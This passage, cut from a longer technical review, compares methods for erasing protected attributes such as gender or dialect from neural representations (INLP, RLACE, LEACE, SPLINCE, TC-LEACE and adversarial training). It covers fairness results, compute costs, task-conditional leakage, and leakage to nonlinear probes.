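| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method wins under at least one selection rule. INLP wins only when models are chosen by accuracy alone. The INLP model chosen this way has the best DTO of the four on the test data but the worst on the development data, 49.7 against 48.8 to 49.6 for the others. INLP's figures come from one run, so this reversal could easily be chance.

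INLP also offers few useful settings here. The seven rules select only three different INLP models. The first has an accuracy of 81.4% and a fairness of 62.4, similar to a model with no removal. The second reaches a fairness of 75.0, but its accuracy is only 53.8%. The third has perfect fairness but an accuracy of 29.8%, about the same as a classifier that treats all groups alike by ignoring the biography and answering "professor" for everyone.

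*Fair Enough* avoids choosing a model by plotting the best fairness available at each level of accuracy and measuring the area under the curve, where larger is better. INLP scores 39.8, one adversary 43.6, three adversaries 44.5 and the version with labels 44.0. This measure compares whole methods, but it also counts models too inaccurate to use, so Han, Baldwin and Cohn suggest restricting the area to acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness.

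### A 2025 comparison with an accuracy floor

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, proposed their own method and applied one selection rule to a wider set of methods. Among models that kept at least 95% of the standard model's accuracy, they chose the one with the lowest average of the TPR gap and a second fairness measure, which compares the distributions of scores between groups. If no setting kept enough accuracy, they chose the most accurate one.

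Among the adversarial baselines, the adversary receives the model's output in AdvDebias, the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, and the representation in LAFTR and CFair. The versions of LAFTR and CFair used here are trained to make the groups indistinguishable within each main-task class. The table gives accuracy and the TPR gap.

| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 71.2 / 39.0 | 79.8 / 15.6 |
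| INLP | 62.4 / 15.3 | 71.7 / 9.7 |
| RLACE | 72.8 / 15.2 | 77.2 / 13.2 |
| AdvDebias | 71.0 / 30.4 | 77.5 / 13.5 |
| LAFTR | 73.4 / 12.8 | 78.8 / 12.4 |
| CFair | 75.0 / 11.9 | 78.4 / 8.9 |

CFair has higher accuracy and a smaller TPR gap than both projection methods on both datasets. AdvDebias has twice RLACE's TPR gap on tweets, so whether adversarial training ranks above projection depends heavily on the choice of adversarial method.

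INLP's low accuracy probably has more to do with the search over settings than with the method. On tweets, its 62.4% is well below the accuracy floor of 67.6%, so presumably none of the settings Shi and colleagues tried reached the floor, and they reported the most accurate one. Yet *fairlib* had an INLP model with 73.3% accuracy and a slightly smaller gap. The same thing happens on biographies, where the floor is 75.8% and the library's INLP model reached 82.3%. A search that included fewer rounds of projection would very likely have found a better INLP model.

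RLACE does not have this problem on either text dataset, so its comparison with the adversaries is more trustworthy. Shi and colleagues also ran RLACE on photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute and four traits to predict. For youth, attractiveness and wavy hair, LAFTR and CFair left TPR gaps between a third and about half the size of RLACE's, with accuracy within about a point. For smiling, RLACE's gap was slightly smaller, at 4.8 points against 5.1 for the other two methods, but its accuracy was 1 to 2 points lower.

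## The size of the edit and the cost of computing it

None of the comparisons with adversarial training so far includes LEACE, the projection method that changes the vectors least. The main test on fairness data in *LEACE* uses the same biographies. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the last-layer vectors of a frozen BERT with INLP, RLACE or LEACE, then trained logistic regression probes on the edited vectors. They plotted each probe's accuracy on gender against the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors.

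Probe accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because any method can reduce it to chance by moving the vectors far enough. LEACE was the only one of the three to reach chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, and INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

Belrose and colleagues then measured how well a linear classifier predicts occupation from the edited vectors.

| Vectors and classifier | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
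| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

The paper is unclear about which classifier produced the second row. It first describes fitting a classifier on the edited vectors but then reports refitting separately, so the row probably comes from the classifier trained on the original vectors. In that row, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women also falls from 0.867 to 0.392.

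### Why refitting widens the gap

Refitting the classifier recovers 0.8 points of accuracy but restores about two thirds of the gap that LEACE had removed. Belrose and colleagues do not explain this. The likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean vectors of men and women overall, but not within a single occupation such as surgeon. The original classifier's weights relied partly on a gender signal that LEACE has removed. Refitting optimises the weights only to predict occupation, so they can rely on features that still differ between men and women in the same occupation.

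Equal overall means can even force such differences. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, and that 80% of the surgeons are men and 80% of the nurses are women. After LEACE, every linear score has the same average for men as for women. Suppose one such score averages +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses when the two genders are weighted equally within each occupation. If men and women had the same average within each occupation, men would average 0.6 overall and women −0.6. To make the overall averages equal, women must score higher than men within the occupations, by an average of 1.2 points across the two. If the gap is the same in both, the averages are 1.6 for female surgeons, 0.4 for male surgeons, −0.4 for female nurses and −1.6 for male nurses.

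The forced difference grows with the distance between the two occupations' scores, so a classifier that separates the occupations better can treat men and women less alike. He and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-valued tasks and attributes. If the task and the attribute are associated, no representation can linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each task class unless it loses all linear information about the task. With 28 occupations, the constraint fixes only an average over occupations, not the gap for any one of them. The published figures do not show which gender the refitted classifier favours.

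INLP's larger effect on the TPR gap in *Null It Out* fits this explanation, because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from a single occupation. But INLP also removed far more dimensions and lowered accuracy more, so the larger effect may have other causes.

The refitted row is the fair comparison with the earlier experiments, because the occupation classifier was also retrained in those after projection. In that row, LEACE reduces the gap by a fifth, compared with a quarter for RLACE on frozen BERT. The 0.084 is the result of editing the vectors but keeping the existing classifier, and there are no matching figures for RLACE or INLP.

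### What carries over from RLACE

The experiment did not include an adversarially trained model. LEACE can therefore be compared with adversarial training only indirectly, through RLACE and INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues had compared with gradient reversal on the same biographies. How much one can infer from this indirect comparison depends on the measure.

The equal-means theorem implies that an adversarially trained encoder can match but not beat LEACE at preventing leakage to linear probes, when leakage is measured by the probes' loss on the data used to fit LEACE.

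RLACE's results for occupation accuracy should carry over fairly well to LEACE when the last layer is retrained. A successful one-dimensional run of RLACE removes nearly the same direction as LEACE, so by the theorem of Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, a new unregularised linear classifier makes nearly the same predictions after either method.

The same reasoning suggests that LEACE would share RLACE's weakness on the TPR gap. The better adversarial methods in *Deep Fair Learning* had smaller gaps than RLACE on tweets and biographies, and they would probably have had smaller gaps than a classifier retrained on LEACE vectors too. This reasoning does not apply to nonlinear leakage, because an adversary with hidden layers can make the encoder discard information that LEACE is not designed to remove.

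### Direct tests

*TEMPER* comes closest to a direct test. It uses vectors from a face-recognition network, and the protected attribute is gender. The main task is to compare the vectors of two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. The paper compares LEACE and INLP with several other methods, including three that train a transformation of the vectors against a gender classifier. Those three are SensitiveNets, PASS (unrelated to the motion-sensor study of that name) and the paper's own method, also called TEMPER.

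LEACE lowered a linear attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, where chance is 50%. It did not lower a neural network's accuracy, which was 95.8% before and 96.0% after. The two older adversarial methods, SensitiveNets and PASS, also failed when leakage was measured by the strongest attacker's accuracy. No setting of SensitiveNets lowered leakage below 92%, and no setting of PASS lowered it to 70%. Keeping only the 42 leading principal components, which requires no gender labels, lowered it to 70.7%.

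TEMPER reduced the strongest attacker's score to 52.5% or less, but it also made face recognition less accurate. With the threshold set so that one in a thousand pairs of different people passes as a match, the system recognised 82.4% of true matches after TEMPER and 97.6% with the original vectors.

The training procedure avoids several weaknesses of ordinary gradient reversal. The gender classifier takes three steps for each step of the transformation. It also trains on stored outputs from earlier steps, which makes it harder for the transformation to return to an old way of hiding gender. The transformation's loss is lower when the classifier is unsure, whereas gradient reversal rewards confident mistakes. The starting weights seem to matter more than the stored outputs. Starting from random weights instead of principal components raised leakage from 51.7% to 65.8% at one setting, while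 dropping the stored outputs made almost no difference.

These results come from attackers trained on one collection of faces and tested on another. At the same setting, attackers trained on half of the test collection reached 53.6% on the other half. A more basic limitation is that the face-recognition network stays frozen, so the study compares LEACE with adversarially trained transformations and provides little evidence about what would happen if the network itself were trained against an adversary.

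Speech researchers have used both approaches, but on different problems. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) uses gradient reversal against gender, age and accent classifiers to train vectors for recognising speakers. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the equal error rate from 23.8% to 29.2%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) uses LEACE to remove gender from the vectors of speech-recognition networks. In recommender systems, *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) uses adversarial training to hide several user attributes at once. None of these fields seems to have a study yet that puts LEACE and an adversarially trained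 encoder through the same test.

### Counting the operations

The methods' computation is easiest to compare by counting operations, where one operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. Here $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the length of each vector. The worked example uses the 255,710 training biographies and BERT's vectors of 768 numbers, so $n = 255{,}710$ and $d = 768$.

**LEACE** needs one pass over the vectors to compute means and covariances. Each vector contributes $d^2$ products to the covariance matrix, so the pass takes about $nd^2$ operations, or $1.5\times10^{11}$. The covariances with a two-valued attribute add only $nd$ operations. Whitening then requires one decomposition of a $d\times d$ matrix, which takes very roughly $10d^3$ operations, or $4.5\times10^9$.

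The pass can use running sums, so the vectors don't all have to be in memory at once. The covariance matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 196 million numbers in the full set of vectors. To remove a different attribute from the same original vectors, one can reuse the decomposition and compute only the new covariances with the attribute, which takes about $2\times10^8$ operations.

**INLP** trains a new classifier in every round and then projects all the vectors again. If training takes $T$ passes over the data, at about $2nd$ operations each, a round takes roughly $2Tnd+nd^2$ operations. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for BERT in *Null It Out*. Assuming $T=100$, 300 rounds take $5.7\times10^{13}$ operations, several hundred times as many as LEACE. Training each classifier on a single occupation would greatly reduce the computation for training, and subtracting one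 direction at a time instead of multiplying by a full matrix could reduce the computation for projection.

RLACE's gradient steps take little compute, but returning to the Fantope after each update to the projection requires an eigendecomposition, again roughly $10d^3$ operations. About 3,400 such updates take 100 times as much computation as the whole LEACE fit, so the reported difference in speed is unsurprising. The regular checks with a fully trained classifier add more computation.

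In their experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues first shortened the vectors to 300 numbers, which reduces the computation for each eigendecomposition by a factor of about 17. But they shortened them with principal component analysis, which usually starts by computing and decomposing the same covariance matrix that LEACE needs. RLACE therefore requires most of the computation of a LEACE fit before its search begins.

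**Adversarial training** must run the encoder forwards and backwards on every pass through the data. BERT has about 85 million weights in its layers, and each is used in roughly one operation per word fragment going forwards and two going backwards. If each biography has 100 fragments, one pass through the data takes about $6.5\times10^{15}$ operations. The adversary adds little computation, but each value of λ requires a new training run.

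| Step | Approximate count | Worked case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | $nd^2+10d^3$ | $1.6\times10^{11}$ |
| INLP, 300 rounds of 100 passes | $300\,(200nd+nd^2)$ | $5.7\times10^{13}$ |
| RLACE, 10,000 steps on the projection | $10{,}000\times10d^3$ | $4.5\times10^{13}$ |
| Computing BERT's vectors once | one forward pass | $2.2\times10^{15}$ |
| Adversarial training, one pass for each of seven λs | 7 forward and backward passes | $4.6\times10^{16}$ |

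These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Actual times also depend on hardware, since a graphics processor multiplies large matrices much more efficiently than it decomposes them.

Projection methods need the vectors, and producing them once takes about 14,000 times as much computation as fitting LEACE (fourth row). For someone who starts from raw text and removes one attribute once, choosing INLP or RLACE over LEACE adds less than 3% to the total computation. LEACE's speed matters more when the vectors already exist, or when someone has to fit many erasures, as in experiments that edit every layer of a language model.

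The sweep over λ takes about 21 times as much compute as calculating the vectors once. A developer who wants a fine-tuned encoder has to train it at least once anyway, so removal doesn't account for all of that compute. The difference also shrinks when the encoder stays frozen and only small layers on top are trained against the adversary, although adversarial runs there still took several times as long as standard ones.

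Unstable training can multiply the number of runs needed. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) tests 11 values of λ on photographs of celebrities. Two methods that train by gradient steps each needed five runs to produce a reliable encoder, while a version with a closed-form solver needed two. If that applies to each value of λ, the sweep takes 55 runs with either gradient-based method and 22 with the closed-form solver.

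### When LEACE erases everything

LEACE makes the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness, but that edit can still be large because it must remove every direction in which the vectors covary with the attribute. An attribute with $k$ values has at most $k-1$ such directions. There can be many of them if $k$ is large or if the attribute is a list of measurements.

If these directions span the whole space, Π in the LEACE formula becomes the identity matrix. Provided the vectors vary in every direction, whitening and unwhitening then cancel:

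$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,I\,W\,(x-\mathbb E[X])=x-(x-\mathbb E[X])=\mathbb E[X]$$

Exact LEACE can give every input the same vector, which erases all other information along with the attribute. With BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, this requires an attribute with at least 769 values, such as the identity of each person in a large dataset. The attribute doesn't have to be related to the vectors. If one assigned people at random to 769 groups, the groups' sample means would almost always differ slightly in every direction, so exact LEACE fitted to that sample would remove everything.

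Weak relationships cause the same problem. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) study what a model learns from raw medical data beyond the features that experts use, by removing the overlap with those features from the model's vectors. In an artificial example, the expert features and the model's vector each have four numbers, and the correlations between matching numbers are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact erasure removes all four from the model's vector, although the expert features explain only 9% of the variance in each of the last two.

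Their alternative removes only directions whose correlation with the expert features reaches a chosen threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two numbers and keeps the last two. Linear guardedness no longer holds, because the remaining numbers still carry some linear information about the expert features.

An erasure can also make the main task impossible for a linear classifier without emptying the whole space. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses LEACE to remove a person's identity from vectors that represent recordings of brain activity. Suppose the main task is to predict whether a person has a diagnosis, so that all of a person's recordings share one label. The mean vector of each group, patients or healthy people, is a weighted average of its members' means. LEACE makes every person's mean equal, so the two groups' means become equal too, and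 no linear classifier can predict the diagnosis with a lower loss than a constant guess. The study therefore measures how much erasure harms the main task only where the label varies between recordings of the same person.

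## When the attribute is correlated with the task

In the EEG example, a person's identity determined the diagnosis, so erasing identity erased the diagnosis too. Most attributes are only partly correlated with the task, as dialect is with sentiment in the skewed tweets. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested INLP and adversarial removal on the same four datasets while varying how often the attribute and the task label agree.

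They wanted a removal method to delete only the features that change when the attribute itself changes, and to keep task features, even those that predict the attribute. Linear guardedness instead rules out any linear prediction of the attribute, whichever features make it possible. The two goals conflict when the attribute and the task are correlated.

### Why a probe picks up task features

Adversarial training and projection methods both rely on a classifier that predicts the attribute, and that classifier will use task features if they make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can use them even when the attribute's own features already give 100% accuracy.

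The proof is about the max-margin classifier, which separates two groups with the widest possible gap. Logistic regression on separable data approaches this classifier if it trains long enough. Here is a small invented dataset in which the sign of the first number gives the attribute and the sign of the second gives the task label.

| Attribute | Task label | Share of examples | Vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
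| + | + | 40% | (1, 1) |
| − | − | 40% | (−1, −1) |
| + | − | 10% | (3, −1) |
| − | + | 10% | (−3, 1) |

A classifier that uses only the first number always gets the attribute right. The examples nearest its boundary are at distance 1, and in all of them the second number has the same sign as the first. If the classifier weights both numbers equally, the distance to these examples grows to √2, or about 1.41. The rare combinations, which were farther from the first boundary, are also at distance √2 from the new one. No other direction gives a wider margin, so the max-margin classifier for the attribute relies on the task as much as on the attribute.

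The general proof follows the same steps. The task features need to separate the two attribute values only among the examples nearest the boundary of the clean classifier, which uses only attribute features. Tilting the classifier slightly towards the task features then widens the margin. The tilt would not help if the rare combinations were just as close to the boundary, so the result does not cover every dataset. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem and proposes estimating the attribute and task directions together. According to Holstege and colleagues, such methods keep more task information but give up linear guardedness.

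### A different failure for each family

INLP's first round projects the example vectors onto the nullspace of (1, 1), which replaces the second number, $x_2$, with $(x_2-x_1)/2$. A task classifier that used only $x_2$ ignored the attribute before the projection, but afterwards its score depends equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The common examples, 80% of the total, land exactly on its threshold, and the rare ones move to ±2. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections cannot undo this mixing, and that each further round that removes something new also shrinks the vectors.

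The theorem for adversarial removal assumes a frozen encoder followed by one trainable linear layer, with a task classifier that in effect uses a single number from that layer. Ideally, this number would contain only task features, but mixing in some of the attribute can widen the task margin. Suppose the hardest positive examples have a task score of 1 and an attribute score of 1, while positive examples with the rarer combination have scores of 3 and −1. Replacing the task score with 0.9 times itself plus 0.44 times the attribute score raises the first group's score from 1 to 1.34 and lowers the second's from 3 to 2.26. The smallest margin grows, and every score keeps its sign, so an adversary that guesses the attribute from the sign is right just as often as before.

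An adversary's accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the clean layer from the mixed one, though its loss might, because the loss also depends on the size of the scores. A second part of the theorem shows that the combined objective can favour the mixed layer, but only for a max-margin loss and with further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training produces such a layer.

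### The four datasets and the spuriousness score

| Dataset | Main task | Attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Dialect |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

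Kumar and colleagues measure the correlation by κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute label agree. κ is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when either label determines the other. The tweets with a skew of 80% have a κ of 0.8. They use RoBERTa as the encoder for the three real datasets and a sum of fixed word vectors for the synthetic one.

A classifier that relies on the attribute will do badly on the minority group, the examples in which the usual link between attribute and task fails. The spuriousness score of a classifier $f$ compares its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

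$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{*}(S_{\min})}\right|$$

$S_{\min}$ is the minority group and $\mathrm{Acc}_{*}$ is the clean classifier's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues get a clean classifier by training on examples that all have the same attribute value, so the attribute cannot help it predict the label.

In the earlier tweet comparison, for example, Han and colleagues' standard model was right on about 51.5% of atypical tweets. If a clean classifier were right on 75% of them (a made-up figure), the standard model's score would be |1 − 51.5/75|, or 0.31. The model trained against one adversary was right on 63.9%, so its score would be 0.15.

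The score also rises when a classifier is bad at the task. Random guessing would be right on 50% of the atypical tweets and score 0.33, even though it ignores dialect. The synthetic texts allow a more direct measure, which is how much the predicted probability changes when a text's length is changed. The correlation between this measure and the spuriousness score was 0.83 in one set of adversarial runs and 0.95 in another, though the reported p-values imply only about six data points in each.

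### INLP on a clean classifier

Removing an attribute should not change a classifier that does not use it. Kumar and colleagues trained such classifiers on examples with a single attribute value, such as only sentences without negation words. They then froze the encoder and the task classifier and ran about 20 rounds of INLP, training the attribute probes on data with different values of κ.

On the three real datasets, accuracy collapsed at every κ tested above 0.5, falling to chance, about 50%, on MultiNLI and below 60% on both tweet datasets. It did not collapse when κ was 0.5. On the synthetic texts, it fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, and fell faster when κ was higher. Amnesic probing, which takes a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a network used the attribute, would wrongly indicate that all these collapsed classifiers had used it.

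Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic texts with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about six rounds. By then, the mixing that the theorem predicts had already happened. Changing a text's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length.

Freezing the task classifier makes these results worse than they would be in most uses of INLP for fairness, which retrain the last layer. Kumar and colleagues also ran a version that retrained the task classifier after every round. Accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three datasets they show when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic texts with κ = 0.8, the effect of length when accuracy first dropped was about 10 points instead of 25.

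Even the retrained results look much worse than Ravfogel and colleagues' run on the dialect tweets, where sentiment accuracy hardly changed over the first 180 rounds at a skew of 80%. Differences in how the probes were trained may explain part of the gap. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each attribute classifier on examples from a single task class, so the task label was constant and could not help predict the attribute. Kumar and colleagues describe no such step for INLP, although they use it to build a clean probe for their spuriousness score.

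They also trained their probes on the real datasets for only one pass through at most 8,000 examples, at a learning rate of 0.00001. A probe trained so briefly would tend to find the strongest feature that predicts the attribute, which after fine-tuning is probably the task feature.

### Adversarial training on a clean classifier

In the adversarial experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa itself, whereas the theorem assumes a frozen encoder. They tried λ values from 0.00001 to 2 and kept the one that reduced the spuriousness score most without harming task accuracy. On MultiNLI, the adversary lowered the score at every κ but left it well above zero. On the two tweet datasets, it did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

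The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to roughly κ and stayed there. Perfect removal of the attribute's own features would give the same result, because the remaining task features still predict the attribute with accuracy κ. So when the attribute and the task are correlated, leakage alone is not enough to determine whether an adversary has removed the right features.

For the clean-classifier test, Kumar and colleagues trained the classifier on data with κ = 0.5, then added the adversary and switched to correlated data. The spuriousness score rose on MultiNLI and the synthetic texts, so the classifier had started to use the attribute.

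On MultiNLI, switching datasets could have caused the rise in scores, with the adversary only partly preventing it, because ordinary training on the correlated data gave even higher scores. A control run that continued training without an adversary would have settled this. The synthetic texts are better evidence that the adversary can raise the score. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, the score stayed at zero with ordinary training but went above zero with adversarial training from the start. With no flipped labels, it stayed at zero with both. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the adversarial model's reliance on length.

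These experiments do not show which family is better, because Kumar and colleagues judge INLP mainly by how much accuracy a frozen classifier loses, and the adversary by the spuriousness score of a network that is still training.

### What LEACE repairs and what it cannot

LEACE appeared a year later, so the study does not include it. LEACE avoids INLP's needless extra rounds. In the example, the mean vector is (1.4, 0.6) for the positive attribute group and (-1.4, -0.6) for the negative group. One round of INLP leaves these means different, so INLP continues and erases everything. LEACE makes them equal in one step. The table shows the second number, the only one the task classifier uses, for examples with a positive task label.

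| Method | Attribute + (common) | Attribute − (rare) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| INLP, one round | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| SPLINCE | 0.625 | 2.5 |

After LEACE, both values are still positive, and for negative task labels they are the same with the sign reversed, so the old task classifier still gets every example right. But the common examples are now closer to the threshold. Their value is 2(1 − κ), or 0.1 at κ = 0.95, where a little noise would cause many errors. This happens because LEACE makes the means of the attribute groups equal, which removes the whole difference between them, including the part that lies in the task feature.

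LEACE would do worse still on a perfectly clean network. If the vectors contain nothing about the attribute beyond what the task label reveals, and both labels are balanced, then

$$\mu_{\text{attribute}+}-\mu_{\text{attribute}-}=(2\kappa-1)\,\big(\mu_{\text{task}+}-\mu_{\text{task}-}\big)$$

For any κ above 0.5, equalizing the attribute means also equalizes the task means, which erases all linear information about the task in one step. Kumar and colleagues' clean encoders may have been close to this case, since attribute probes scored about 50% when κ was 0.5. LEACE would therefore probably have failed their test at high κ. At κ = 0.5, the two attribute means would already be nearly equal, so LEACE would change little, whereas INLP still ruined the synthetic-text classifier.

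### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, the method that Holstege and colleagues propose, adds a second condition to LEACE's:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

Here $Z$ is the attribute and $Y$ is the task label. The first condition guards the attribute by removing its covariance with the vectors, and the second keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. SPLINCE is the smallest edit that meets both conditions. No such edit exists when the two original covariances point in the same direction, so SPLINCE does not work for the perfectly clean network.

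In the example, the covariance between the second number and the task label (coded as ±1) is 1. LEACE lowers it to 0.64, while SPLINCE keeps it at 1. But SPLINCE's values of 0.625 and 2.5 are just LEACE's 0.4 and 1.6 multiplied by 1.5625. A linear classifier refitted without regularisation can do this scaling itself, so its predictions are identical under the two methods.

Holstege and colleagues therefore tested SPLINCE where the scale matters. They fine-tuned BERT to tell professors from people in other occupations, varied the correlation with gender, and refitted a regularised classifier after erasing gender. When the training correlation was strong, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE on test data without the correlation. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of occupation and gender, was also higher.

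Holstege and colleagues also applied LEACE and SPLINCE to the last layer of Llama language models without refitting anything. They wanted to stop stereotypes about a profession from affecting the choice between "he" and "she", but to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. The factor was 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, the factor fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE, so preserving the covariance does not always preserve behaviour. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

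The advantage over LEACE disappears in a broader comparison. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested several erasure methods on frozen features from four datasets, including Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which bird type correlates with background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with linear leakage below 10% on their scale for every method.

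| Method | Waterbirds | Biographies | Dialect tweets | Jigsaw comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 53.3 |
| INLP | 27.9 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| RLACE | 14.6 | 59.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| Separation, then LEACE | 74.5 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |

SPLINCE and LEACE give almost identical results throughout. On Waterbirds, both reduce one group's accuracy to far below the 50% that guessing would give. This may be because erasure can overcorrect and make previously easy groups the hard ones, as the example suggests. There, common cases have a value of 0.4 after LEACE and rare ones have 1.6.

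The last row comes from Pont and Garth's own method, which trains a transformation to separate the task from the attribute before LEACE erases the attribute. Low linear leakage therefore doesn't by itself require such poor worst-group accuracy. Much of the accuracy loss comes from how the frozen features mix the task and the attribute.

### Hidden overall but visible within a task class

The example also shows that a successful erasure can leave information about the attribute. After LEACE, the two attribute groups have equal means, but anyone who knows that an example's task label is positive can tell its attribute exactly, because the second number is 0.4 in one group and 1.6 in the other. This is what He and colleagues call conditional leakage, the information about the attribute that the vectors add to what the task label already reveals.

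Conditional leakage can occur even if the task and the attribute are unrelated. Let both be independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, and release only their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The released bit alone says nothing about the attribute, but together with the task label it determines the attribute completely. (It also says nothing about the task on its own, so it would be a useless release.)

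The problem is unavoidable for useful releases once the task and the attribute are associated. The surgeons and nurses example showed this for linear erasure, and He et al. prove it for perfect erasure, which defeats nonlinear classifiers too. Suppose an observer who knew the task label could learn nothing more about the attribute from a released score. The attribute groups contain different shares of each task class, so any score that carried information about the task would be distributed differently in the two groups. Hiding the attribute overall means cancelling that difference, which is possible only if the score is distributed differently between the groups within a task class.

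He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

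| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, from the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the LEACE vectors still predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. A common check would miss this, since the vectors predict the tube less well than the diagnosis does. The conflict between the two kinds of guarding explains only a small part of the remaining predictability. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors to be released, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of just 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. Nonlinear information accounts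 for most of the rest.

LEACE also lowers the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176 and makes treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones, the same reversal as in the example. SPLINCE, which preserves the task covariance, does not help here either. Its results for refitted linear classifiers differ from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), He and colleagues' alternative, equalises the attribute means within each task class and lets the overall means differ. In the example, it leaves the second number at 1 for both groups in the table. The attribute can still be predicted with 80% accuracy through the task label, but the vectors add no further information about it. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of LEACE's loss in linear task performance, with almost the same conditional leakage.

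The benefit depends on a strong association between the attribute and the task. Across 85 mostly weakly associated pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the overall reduction in the loss that He and colleagues test was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of attribute and task label. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the direction to remove in that group is hard to estimate.

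Adversarial training can also remove an attribute within each task class. The versions of CFair and LAFTR that outperformed RLACE on both text datasets do this, whereas RLACE removes gender or dialect without regard to task class. Part of their lead may therefore come from working within classes and not from training the network against an adversary.

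## Leakage to nonlinear probes

Linear erasure can succeed completely and still leave an attribute easy for a nonlinear probe to recover. Suppose each vector is a single number. In group A, half the numbers are −1 and half are +1. In group B, half are −3 and half are +3. Both groups have a mean of zero, so by the equal-means theorem the numbers already linearly guard the group, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But a probe that uses the absolute value can tell the groups apart every time.

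A small neural network can also separate the groups. Many networks use hidden units called ReLUs, which output a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If one ReLU receives $x$ and another receives $-x$, their outputs add up to $|x|$, and a threshold at 2 separates the groups. A linear probe would also succeed if given $x^2$ as an extra input, because the average of $x^2$ is 1 in group A and 9 in group B. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) contains a similar example in two dimensions, with two points in each group, where a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

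### Gender in GloVe word vectors

In the paper that introduced INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues measured this leakage on GloVe, a set of word vectors. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased, judged by each vector's position along the direction between "he" and "she", and added 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, it scored 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer scored 85.0%.

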